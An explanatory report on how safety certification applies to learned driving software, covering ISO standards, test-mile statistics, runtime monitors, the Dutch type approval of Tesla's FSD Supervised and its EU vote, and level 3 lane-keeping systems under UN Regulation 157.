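# Certifying learned control software in road vehicles and robots

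## What certification asks for, and why learned software fits it badly

Certification is the process by which a maker shows that a product meets the safety rules for its kind, usually before customers receive it. Engineers and regulators developed the rules for road vehicles and industrial robots when people wrote control software line by line. Much of the newer control software is a learned policy, a neural network that takes in camera images and other sensor readings and outputs a steering angle or an arm movement. Its behaviour comes from the data on which a developer trained it. A car has an end-to-end system if a single learned model covers the whole path from perception to driving decision.

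*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and the car industry, describes two differences between learned and conventional software that matter for certification. Data, rather than instructions, determine what a learned component does, and learning is stochastic, while conventional software is essentially deterministic. The second difference lies mostly in the training. A finished network can return the same output for the same input every time, but two training runs on the same data can produce different networks.

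### Who gives permission, and for what

Countries differ in who does the certifying. The European Union's regulation on vehicle approval (2024) defines type approval as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component satisfies the relevant administrative and technical provisions. For example, a firm submits a new headlamp design for testing, and once it has the certificate, it may fit that lamp to a million cars.

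The United States relies on self-certification, in which the law requires the manufacturer to certify that a vehicle complies with the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA (2020), restated this rule in a notice on its test procedures. NHTSA issues no approvals, though it has run compliance tests since 1968. The same headlamp would go on sale in Ohio once its maker had certified it, and the agency might test it a year later. The maker of a learned policy therefore has to convince an outsider before the first sale in Europe, but in the United States possibly only after something has gone wrong.

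What has to be certified depends on whether a person or the system is driving. SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the system may assist by steering and braking, but a human driver supervises and must be ready to step in at any moment. In the glossary of the International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), the term automated driving system (ADS) applies only to levels 3 to 5, where hardware and software together perform the whole driving task. At level 3 the system may still ask a human to take over. At level 4 it needs no human as long as it stays within its stated conditions, and at level 5 it can drive wherever a person could. A car that holds its lane on the motorway for an hour is therefore still an assisted car if the driver has to supervise it, while a taxi that drives with nobody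 in the driver's seat has an ADS.

The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, sees a legal gap for automated driving systems (ADS). States wrote one set of rules for drivers and another for vehicles, and an ADS fits neither. Driving tests examine people, and states wrote the vehicle rules assuming that a person would be in control.

Levels 3 and 4 mean little without an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of road, speed, weather and traffic for which the maker designed the system. An airport shuttle might have an ODD of one fenced route, at most 25 km/h, in daylight and without snow. A narrow ODD makes the safety claim easier to support because the claim covers fewer conditions, but someone also has to show that the shuttle detects when snow begins to fall.

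The document that carries such a claim is the safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UN regulation of 2026 on driverless vehicles also calls for one. For the shuttle, the top claim would be that it carries passengers along its route without unreasonable risk, meaning risk above the level that the rules accept. One claim supporting this would be that the shuttle stops for people on the track. The evidence for that would include brake measurements and test runs with dummies, along with an argument for why a dummy is a fair stand-in for a traveller bent over a suitcase.

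### From a hazard to a test

Conventional safety engineering builds a safety case by tracing requirements from hazards down to code. The main automotive standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction, for example because a sensor fails or a program contains a bug. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the steps the standard prescribes. Engineers list the hazards and rate the risk of each. The rating determines an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, which sets how rigorous the development must be. For every hazard, the engineers set a safety goal, which they refine into functional requirements, then technical ones, then requirements for hardware and software. Programmers write code to meet the software requirements, and testers work back up from the code, checking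 each stage against its requirements.

For a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, the hazard is following too closely. The safety goal is to keep a gap in which the car can stop. One resulting software requirement might be to request braking within 50 milliseconds once the gap falls below 1.5 seconds (the numbers are invented). The code contains a comparison with 1.5 and a call to the brake controller, and the test suite contains a test that feeds in a gap of 1.4 seconds and measures the delay. An assessor can trace the connection between the hazard and that line of code in either direction.

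ISO 26262 rests on the premise, as Salay and Czarnecki formulate it, that adequate rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. The process doesn't require anyone to measure how often the finished software fails on the road. This premise has served well for programs that people can read, but it is harder to defend for learned software.

A car can also cause harm when every part is working. A camera system may meet its specification and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases. It gives guidance for avoiding unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies" in the specification or performance of the system. Most concerns about learned policies fall under this standard, since a network that misreads a scene has usually not malfunctioned in the ordinary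 sense. But Salay and Czarnecki found that a draft of the standard dealt with performance limits in the hazard analysis and in vehicle-level testing, and had no counterpart to the detailed software requirements of ISO 26262.

### Where the trace breaks

The first problem is the specification. A complete requirement for recognising pedestrians is hard to write, because people wear costumes, push prams, lie in the road and stand half behind vans. Rules capture such a category only in part, so developers use learning to get the rest from examples. They then have a training set instead of a specification, and Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that it is not an adequate substitute. A specification covers every case that falls under it, possibly infinitely many, while a training set is a finite sample with no guarantee that it represents what the car will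 meet, and the dangerous situations tend to be the rare ones. Training also does not count as verification, because a model fitted to a set of examples is expected to perform well on those same examples.

Learned software can still be traced in part. The top-level requirement, that the car identify pedestrians, is easy to state and to link to a hazard. Engineers can specify what the data must contain and check the data against that specification. They can also write partial rules. In an example from Salay and colleagues, a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, and a developer can use this rule to filter out false detections. The trace lacks its middle step, a requirement that defines exactly which images contain a person.

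Learned software is also hard to check by reading it. In the cruise control, a reviewer can find the comparison with 1.5 and see whether it is right. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing from reading them. If reviewers could read a pedestrian detector's logic, they might spot bad reasoning even without a written specification, because everyone knows what pedestrians look like.

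Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 stays usable when software either lacks a specification or is unreadable. They gave double weight to the highly recommended methods. For readable software without a specification, the usable share is 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing. For unreadable software with a specification, it is 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing. A learned pedestrian detector is unreadable and also lacks a specification. Their table gives no figure for that combination, but the share cannot exceed the lower figure in each column, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods stay usable. These scores are only a rough guide because they don't account for how many faults each method finds.

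Retraining also complicates certification. When a programmer corrects the cruise control, the change touches a few lines, and the team can work out which tests to run again. Retraining a network to handle cyclists at dusk may change every weight, including those that matter at roundabouts. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce networks that behave alike but differ greatly in structure, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. End-to-end systems are harder still to assess, because ISO 26262 is written for systems made of separate components that assessors can understand one at a time. An end-to-end network may develop something like components during training, but a slightly different training set can rearrange them arbitrarily. In 2017 the three researchers recommended that the standard should not encourage end-to-end learning at all.

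ISO has since responded with *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), which applies to safety-related systems in series-production vehicles that use AI. It adapts and extends both older standards, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) says ISO/PAS 8800 defines what a maker must achieve but leaves open how to verify or quantify the result. The paper proposes its own method for filling part of this gap, so the objection helps its case. Still, the objection fits the history, since the middle of the chain was not missing for lack of a standard.

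### What test miles can prove

If nobody can read the policy, one might simply drive it and count the failures. There is a short formula for how much a clean record proves. Suppose the chance of a failure is the same, p, in every mile, and independent of what happened in the miles before. Then the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

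(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So

p ≈ 3/n

This rule, called the rule of three, holds for any unit of exposure, whether miles, hours or grasps by a robot arm. After 300 grasps without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in a hundred.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous car is no worse than human drivers, one needs 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would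 raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, by the report's formula for tests with failures.

They also asked harder questions than whether the car is no worse. Their answers, in miles of driving:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
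| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one (with 80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The power in the last row is the chance that the test detects the improvement if it is real. A developer can gather a meaningful record on crashes and, over a longer period, on injuries, but deaths are too rare for any test programme of the size Kalra and Paddock considered. They concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and would need other evidence, such as simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies.

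The human benchmark has barely changed since. The rate for 2025 was an estimated 1.10, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), which puts the first figure in the table at about 273 million miles. NHTSA projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026 in its *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), which would raise the figure to 303 million. The benchmark is crude because it covers motorcycles, heavy trucks and every kind of road, so an ADS with a narrow ODD should be compared with human drivers in the same conditions.

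Increasing the fleet from 100 cars to 3,000 on the same schedule would cut the time needed to drive 275 million miles to five months, but two difficulties would remain. First, the miles must be driven before certification if they are to support the certificate, and they must be driven on public roads, so the public would bear the risk that the test is meant to rule out. Second, the formula assumes one p for all n miles, but retraining can change p. If the developer releases a new model every month, no model accumulates five months of driving, and the total on the company's website combines miles driven by different models. The developer may have good reasons to think that the new model is at least as safe as the old one. Because the new model has no miles on its first day, the safety claim then depends on those reasons, and the safety case must include them.

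### Watching the policy while it runs

Besides preventing or finding faults, engineers following ISO 26262 can tolerate them and keep them from causing harm. Salay and colleagues thought such tolerance was unavoidable for learned components in high-risk functions, because they doubted that better training data alone could ever bring the error rate low enough. One of their suggestions was to run two pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets, and to treat disagreement between them as a warning.

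That is a simple case of a runtime monitor, which is software that watches a system in operation and raises an alarm or triggers the fallback. The fallback is the action that brings the vehicle or robot to a safer state, such as stopping a car at the roadside or halting a robot arm in mid-movement. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the safety lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 also includes monitoring AI behaviour in operation.

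An external monitor checks physical quantities or the policy's outputs. It might compare the distance to the nearest obstacle with the car's stopping distance, and brake when the margin runs out. Engineers can write such a monitor by hand, which restores the chain from hazard to requirement to code to test for the monitor, though not for the policy. If the monitor is simple enough to verify and has the power to intervene, the safety case can rely on it and make fewer claims about the network. But the monitor can detect only problems that affect what it measures. If the policy misreads a police officer's hand signal, a distance check will not detect the danger until the car is close to hitting something.

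An internal monitor reads the network's hidden-layer activations, the numbers that its intermediate layers compute between the camera image and the steering command. It is meant to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data on which the developer trained the network. Dense fog, for instance, might produce activations unlike any that occurred in training, and the monitor could then raise an alarm before a bad command reaches the wheels.

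A monitor that reads a network's activations is odd certification evidence, because the activations are part of the structure that assessors cannot interpret. Retraining can also rearrange that structure, so a monitor that worked on last month's model may be reading noise in this month's. Safety depends on the monitor's miss rate, the share of real failures for which it raises no timely alarm, and the rule of three applies here too. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses no more than 1% of failures, a developer needs about 300 real failures that resemble those that will occur on the road, and the monitor must catch every one in time. However, the activations may carry a warning that no outside measurement contains, and experiments can test whether they do and how reliably. An approval authority would have to answer a harder question, which is whether a network's internal computations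 can be evidence that it is safe.

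## Tesla's supervised driving system in Europe: type approval of a learned policy

On 10 April 2026 RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved a driver assistance system that Tesla was then selling as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised. The Netherlands was the first European country to allow the system outside test drives, as heise online reported in *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (2026). The system steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways and in towns, and it changes lanes, turns at junctions and drives round roundabouts without waiting for a command. Tesla's *Article 39*, a public dossier for European regulators, describes the system's core as a neural network that learned to imitate good human driving, and calls the approach end-to-end. In 2017 Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki had advised against encouraging this kind of software.

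The driver must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible, so the system is at level 2. It falls under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where countries agree on common vehicle rules. Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", which steer and control speed for long stretches while a human supervises. UN Regulation 185, the 2026 rules for driverless vehicles, does not apply.

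### What Regulation 171 requires

A maker may use any technology, including a neural network, provided that the car behaves as the regulation requires. Some requirements are stricter than others. "The system shall" means that the car must comply in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" marks behaviour that UNECE generally expects but that circumstances may prevent, and "shall be designed to" marks requirements that are easier to check in the design than on the road. Avoiding a collision that the car has detected in advance and recognising the speed limit are only "shall aim to" requirements. UNECE accepts that a system may not follow every country's traffic rules, and relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate.

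Before approval, the authority audits the maker's documents and safety management and tests the car on a track and on public roads. After approval, the maker must report on how the system performs in customer use. The maker also declares the system's boundaries, which serve the same purpose as an ODD, and states which of them the car can detect. For each boundary the car cannot detect, the maker must convince the authority that the inability to detect it does not affect safety.

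Much of the rest concerns the driver. If a driver at 50 km/h looks down at a phone, the car must prompt the driver to look at the road within 5 seconds, and escalate the warning with a sound or vibration within another 3. If the driver still doesn't look up, within 5 more seconds the car must tell the driver to take over. It must begin to bring itself to a safe stop no later than 10 seconds after the first escalated warning. The car can therefore travel for up to 18 seconds, or 250 metres, before it begins to stop. If the driver lets go of the wheel, the car must request hands on the wheel after 5 seconds, or after 10 if it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road.

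Tesla's system allows hands-off driving and starts manoeuvres by itself, but the paragraphs for these two features in the original version of the regulation contain only the word "Reserved".

### The exemption

Tesla asked for five exemptions from the amended version of the regulation, known as the 01 series. Two would let the system start manoeuvres itself and omit the hands-on request, on motorways and on other roads, as long as the car can monitor the driver visually. A third would let it start a manoeuvre even while it is warning an inattentive driver. A fourth would relax the cap on sideways acceleration, and the fifth would let the car exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match the surrounding traffic.

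Tesla first argues that the network's driving comes from a "continuous probabilistic optimization", which is incompatible with deterministic rules. The list of exemptions supports this only weakly, because every item on it is something the car does, and a hand-written program that did the same things would need the same exemptions. A learned policy that asked for hands on the wheel and waited for the driver's confirmation could, in principle, go through the ordinary procedure. Tesla's other argument, that the limits stop the network from taking learned actions that may be safer in context, is more persuasive.

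Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's law on vehicle approval, allows approval of new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The maker has to show that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that follows those rules. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country, and ask the European Commission to authorise an EU-wide approval. Other member states may recognise the provisional approval in the meantime.

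RDW points out that Ford had already used Article 39 for BlueCruise, which allows hands-off driving on motorways, and that BMW has an approval for hands-off motorway driving with automated lane changes. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, objects that Tesla's approval goes much further. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* argues that hands-off driving with system-initiated manoeuvres in towns goes beyond what even the next round of amendments to Regulation 171 would allow. RDW's public explanations do not list which of Tesla's five requests it accepted.

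### What RDW tested

RDW set out its evidence after a debate in the Dutch parliament on 16 June. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the assessment took more than 18 months. RDW made over 1,000 test runs of its own and reports more than 3,000 hours of testing, on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million km of driving with the system in Europe.

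Most of the 1.8 million km must have come from Tesla, because covering that distance in 3,000 hours would take an average speed of 600 km/h. RDW says that it checked how Tesla had collected the data and whether they were complete and accurate, and that its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

Press figures for the distance driven differ. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) gives 1.6 million km and more than 400 compliance requirements. That distance is about one million miles, so it may have been converted from a rounded number. Tesla reports 793,000 miles, or about 1.3 million km, for its engineering fleet in eight European countries.

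Whichever figure is right, the distance is too short to show much about how often the system crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car must drive 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that its rate of reported crashes is no higher than that of American drivers. The Dutch evidence covers 1.1 million miles, and RDW has not said how many crashes occurred over that distance. The statistical case must therefore rest mainly on events more frequent than crashes.

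RDW compared the test vehicles with the most recent Teslas driving in Europe without the system. This is a sensible baseline, because a comparison with all cars would mix the software's effect with the benefits of a new car's brakes and airbags. But Tesla describes its European fleet as having engineering drivers, who probably supervise the system more carefully than ordinary owners do.

RDW hasn't published which events it compared. One possible comparison is in Tesla's dossier, which reports 77 to 97% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking in Europe with the system in use than in manually driven Teslas. Emergency braking happens often enough to count, and fewer activations are a good sign. But the measure is incomplete, because a car that runs a red light at an empty junction may not trigger the emergency brake.

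The dossier also reports over 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities, each a single encounter with a feature such as a traffic light or zebra crossing. Tesla counted no safety-critical events. The car passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77, or one in 90. At that rate, a driver who crosses ten roundabouts a day would see a failure about every nine days, though a failed test is much less serious than a collision.

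Outsiders can't check most of this. RDW says it cannot always give substantive answers because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval. ETSC had put nine questions to RDW, and attached them to its letter to the Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026). In one, ETSC asks for the evidence behind RDW's statement that correct use of the system contributes positively to road safety, and in particular for evidence of any benefit beyond that of the emergency braking and lane-keeping that the EU already requires.

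### What 24 million kilometres support

The most quoted figure comes from June, after the approval, when RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". By the rule of three, if there were no such incidents over that distance, we can be 95% confident that their rate is below one per 8 million km.

RDW does not say what counts as a relevant incident. Regulation 171's definition of a "safety-critical occurrence" could be used: a collision, with the system switched on, in which someone needs medical assistance or an airbag or similar device deploys. If RDW meant that, the record is fairly informative, because the American rate of reported injuries in Kalra and Paddock's table is one per 2.1 million km. If RDW left out collisions that it did not attribute to the system, the record is much weaker evidence.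 In either case, it provides little evidence about deaths, which occur in the United States about once in 150 million km.

It is also unclear which kilometres RDW counted. The sentence refers to cars that have the system, so the total could include driving with it switched off. The 24 million km works out to around 9 km per car per day for 40,000 cars over the ten weeks since the approval. This is low for a car's total driving, so the figure may well cover only kilometres with the system on, or include cars that got the system partway through those weeks. RDW should be able to clarify this, because makers must report the distance driven in active and passive mode separately.

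Even on the most favourable reading, the record belongs to the network and its supervising driver together. In the simplest model,

collision rate = rate of dangerous network errors × share of errors that the driver fails to correct

The Dutch record limits only the product of two rates, how often the network makes a dangerous error and how often the driver fails to correct one. If drivers fail to correct one error in a thousand, a collision rate of one per 8 million km is compatible with a dangerous error every 8,000 km. If drivers relax and start to miss one in a hundred, the same network would have a collision every 800,000 km. To judge the network itself, an authority would need to count driver interventions, and RDW has published no such count.

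### The driver as a safety measure

The driver serves as both runtime monitor and fallback. According to RDW, a cabin camera and other sensors check that the driver is watching the road and has their hands free to steer. After repeated inattention, the driver temporarily cannot activate the system.

RDW relies heavily on driver monitoring to justify the approval. It first said that continuous, strict monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. By June it said that the monitoring made the system at least as safe. Tesla also argues that judging the system only on how it carries out manoeuvres would misrepresent its design, because driver monitoring and driver education are safety measures too.

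Relying on the driver to catch errors is a legitimate way to build a safety case, and it means less has to be proved about a network that nobody can interpret. But the case then depends on the driver noticing an error in time. The regulation's introduction gives a reason to doubt this. As a system improves, its driver trusts it more and may supervise it less closely. UNECE adds that monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot yet detect when a driver is thinking about something else while watching the road.

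Tesla's evidence on driver attention comes mostly from North America. Of 513 million lane changes made with the system active, 2.5% came within 7 seconds after a driver-monitoring warning. Tesla takes this as evidence of high attentiveness, though it amounts to almost 13 million lane changes. The figure also depends on what the monitor can detect, and Tesla notes that it comes from the North American version. In Europe, over 90% of drivers made at least one relevant check, such as a glance in a mirror, before the car crossed the lane line, but they were driving Tesla's engineering vehicles.

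One exemption Tesla requested is hard to reconcile with the argument. Regulation 171 prohibits the car from starting a manoeuvre while it is warning a disengaged driver, so the driver monitor has some control over the policy. Tesla asked to be exempt from this restriction. If RDW agreed, the car can start a lane change even when the monitor indicates that nobody is supervising.

ETSC asked RDW how hands-off driving affects reaction times and what the car does if the driver is holding a phone. It also cited a March 2026 finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board that overreliance on assisted driving systems had contributed to two fatal crashes. Such overreliance may take months to develop, but the June record covers only ten weeks, when many owners were new to the system and perhaps still wary of it. For now, RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, which should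 make a slow decline in drivers' attention easier to spot.

### Tesla's accident figures

Tesla has also claimed that the system is up to ten times safer than a human driver and could have saved 32,000 lives. According to EVwire, critics who spoke to Reuters objected that Tesla had compared its airbag-deployment crashes with a broader American crash rate that includes milder crashes, and that the figure for lives saved assumes every vehicle in the United States is a Tesla with the system. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) quotes an ETSC spokesman who wants Tesla to give its data to a university for independent verification.

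RDW says it based its approval on other figures, but these matter for the countries that Tesla approached afterwards. A ministry that has not done 18 months of testing has less evidence to weigh against a company's slides.

The dossier makes more careful claims. It reports that in North America, cars using the system have 40 to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. Tesla states that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that they show associations, not causes. Drivers choose when to switch the system on. If they prefer to drive themselves in snow or through roadworks, the manual figures include more of the harder driving, which makes the system look safer than it is.

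In September the company added a European figure of 4.1 times fewer crashes over 102 million km (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*). That distance is long enough for meaningful crash statistics, but more kilometres will not correct for drivers choosing when to use the system. An outside researcher would need the trip-level data to attempt that correction.

### Speed limits and responsibility

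Governments have disagreed most sharply over speeding. The original version of Regulation 171 lets a driver set a speed above the limit, with a warning, but forbids a default offset, which is a standing instruction to exceed whatever limit applies. Tesla's European software has a setting called Speed Offset. In April the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against EU approval unless Tesla removed the speeding function, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026). The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body that represents Sweden on the EU committee, was still assessing the matter in June.

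Countries that had approved the system replied that the driver is responsible. Denmark's road authority told Reuters that drivers are fully responsible for keeping to the speed limit. According to Just Auto, an Estonian official gave the driver's responsibility as the reason for approving the system despite worries about speeding. This position is consistent with Regulation 171, which leaves responsibility with the driver throughout. It establishes who pays a speeding fine but does less to protect a pedestrian in a 30 km/h zone, because the danger depends on the car's speed regardless of who is liable.

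Tesla supports its request to exceed the speed limit with 708 samples of European driving in which the system had done so. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was no faster than the median of the traffic around it. The study shows that the car keeps pace with surrounding traffic, as one might expect of a policy trained on human driving, but it does not establish whether that traffic was moving at a safe speed.

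Germany negotiated a compromise that cut the maximum offset from 50% above the speed limit to 10%, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. In a 30 km/h zone, that means 33 km/h instead of 45. The cap is an ordinary engineering requirement, and an assessor can test it without knowing anything about the network. But it applies to the limit the car detects, so if the car misreads a 30 sign as 50, the cap allows 55 km/h.

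The German transport ministry had also called the name Full Self-Driving misleading. In October Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe but kept the old name in the United States, according to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones discussion on Tesla’s Autopilot*. Germany has not approved the system nationally, but the ministry wrote on 6 October that it supported rapid EU approval.

France took longer to persuade. In July its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, considered Tesla's guarantees on speeding and driver attention insufficient. French officials began road tests with two cars in September, and on 4 December Tabarot announced that France would vote in favour. He cited the tests, technical changes and guarantees that Tesla had given at France's request but, according to KultureGeek's *Tesla FSD : la France donne son feu vert pour la conduite assistée*, did not say what the changes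 were. Three days before his announcement, ETSC had called on member states to vote no. San Vicente (2026) reports in *L'Europe vote le 15 décembre sur le FSD de Tesla* that the system broke the speed limit on 16 of 29 stretches of 30 km/h zone measured in Brussels.

### How an update gets approved

In the United States, Tesla can send new driving software to customers' cars without prior approval. In Europe, it has to tell the authority that granted the approval about every modification to the approved type. Under section 11 of Regulation 171, if the authority considers appreciable adverse effects unlikely, it can record a "revision", which mostly involves updating documents. Otherwise it can demand further tests before extending the approval, or decide that the maker needs a new one.

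To make versions traceable, the maker assigns an identification number to the software relevant to the approval and must comply with a separate UN regulation on managing software updates. If the system changes significantly during a reporting period, the maker's report must distinguish the results before and after the change.

RDW has already used the procedure to assess and approve a set of changes that included the new name. A retrained network is much harder to judge than a changed name on a display, and section 11 lets the authority decide how much retesting to do. TechCentral.ie reports that an authority tests every update before release and can refuse it, but RDW has not published what those tests consist of.

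Repeating the original programme would catch a large deterioration but could miss a small one. If RDW made 1,000 runs with the new version and saw no failure, the true rate could still be one failure in 333 such runs. The 24 million km from the spring were driven with earlier software.

### From one country to twenty-seven

Eleven countries have recognised the Dutch approval. Lithuania and Estonia were the first, followed by Belgium and Denmark on 10 June, Slovenia in September and Italy on 19 November. The Czech Republic, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia and Finland had also recognised it by then.

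These recognitions add less independent evidence than one might expect from their number. Belgium relied on the Dutch test data and on 5,000 km driven with a single car, according to newmobility.news' *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues* (2026). ETSC (2026) noted that the Danish motoring association FDM reported a serious error in the system's behaviour after making its own assessment. The Danish road authority approved the system anyway.

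Approval for the whole EU depends on the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, where the member states vote on the Commission's draft decision. It takes a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Tesla Mag (2026) worked out how the numbers stand:

| Countries in favour | States | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve that already allow the system | 12 | 28.6% |
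| With Germany | 13 | 47.1% |
| With Germany and France | 14 | 62.4% |
| Needed | 15 | 65% |

With France's vote, one more state with at least 2.6% of the population would be enough, or two smaller states that reach that share together. The table counts every country that allows the system at home as a vote in favour, but none of them has to vote that way. Estonia had approved the system but was still undecided in June about how to vote.

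The committee discussed the matter in June and October without voting. Its agenda for 15 December 2026 allots thirty minutes to the Dutch request and, for the first time, lists it "with possible vote". As of 4 December, the Commission could still postpone the vote again. If the committee approves the request, the Commission would still have to adopt the decision before Tesla could switch the system on by remote update. According to the Danish road authority, a rejection would cause the Dutch approval to lapse within six months, and the national recognitions would lapse with it.

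A vote in favour would also have effects beyond Tesla. Once the Commission has authorised an exemption, Article 40 of the same EU law requires it to take immediate steps to adapt the rules, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. ETSC therefore regards the vote as a major policy decision on assisted driving. It objects that the committee will vote in private, with no formal way for outside experts to question the evidence.

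## Automated lane keeping: approval inside a narrow operating domain

Tesla's approval depends on a driver who watches the road. At level 3 the driver may look away, so the maker can't count on anyone to catch the software's errors and instead limits where and when the software drives. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the outer limits for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches without input from the driver. A driver can activate such a system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

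The regulation came into force in January 2021 with a maximum speed of 60 km/h. An amended version, in force since January 2023, allows lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h.

### Three systems and their domains

Japan's transport ministry gave the first approval, to Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot, in November 2020 (Honda, 2020). It did so under Japanese law, two months before Regulation 157 came into force, but the system does the same job as the systems the regulation covers. Honda planned to build 100 Legend saloons with it.

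Mercedes-Benz sold Drive Pilot in the S-Class and the electric EQS. It worked at up to 95 km/h in Germany but only 60 km/h in the United States, according to Carscoops. Mercedes left it out of the S-Class facelift of January 2026, and EVMagz expected the updated EQS to lose it later in the year. BMW announced Personal Pilot L3 for the 7 Series in Germany in late 2023. It dropped the system with that car's facelift in spring 2026, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026).

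A maker can describe a domain using ISO 34503 (2023), a standard that sorts operating conditions under three headings. Scenery covers the road and its fixed surroundings. Environmental conditions include weather, light and connections such as satellite positioning. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the car's own motion. Under each heading, the maker breaks the conditions down into specific attributes and states which values the domain includes. The table sorts the main limits of two systems under these headings. The BMW limits come from BMWBlog and BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023), and the Honda limits come from Kobo's *Efforts of Road Transport Bureau, MLIT For the Realization of Automated Driving* (2022).

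| | BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Honda Traffic Jam Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Motorways, but not construction zones or toll plazas | Expressways and highways with a median strip, but not sharp curves, service areas or toll gates |
| Environmental conditions | Day or night, but not in rain or below 3 °C | Needs correct data from a high-precision map and satellite positioning |
| Dynamic elements | Up to 60 km/h | Below 30 km/h to start, then up to about 50 km/h |

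Sorting the conditions makes omissions easier to spot. Rain is an environmental condition, but a wet road surface belongs under scenery. A maker who excludes rain must still decide whether the car may drive on a wet road after the rain stops.

### From a declared limit to a stopped car

The maker declares the domain in its application and lists the types of situation in which the car will ask the driver to take over. The approval authority then assesses whether the system is free from unreasonable risk within that domain.

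The car must also enforce those limits on the road. Regulation 157 requires the system to recognise every situation in which it must hand back control, whereas Regulation 171 lets a maker leave some boundaries undetected. The system can start only if the driver is belted and available, the self-check has found no fault, and the road and environmental conditions permit. If any of these requirements is no longer met, the car must normally ask the driver at once to take over.

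The system can check some limits with a thermometer or a map. Visibility is harder, because the system has to detect when its sensors' range is shorter than usual, and then slow down or hand over. The required forward range is 46 m for a system limited to 60 km/h and 150 m for one limited to 130 km/h. These figures assume a deceleration of 5 m/s². At that rate, a car needs 28 m to stop from 60 km/h, which leaves 18 m, or 1.1 seconds, to react. From 130 km/h it needs 130 m, which leaves 20 m, or about half a second.

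The regulation calls the request to the driver a transition demand. If the car knows it will leave its domain, for instance at a motorway exit, it must make the request early enough to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. After the request, it normally drives on for at least 10 seconds and then aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 60 km/h, driving on and braking take about 200 m in total, far beyond the required sensor range, so the car needs a map or other advance information.

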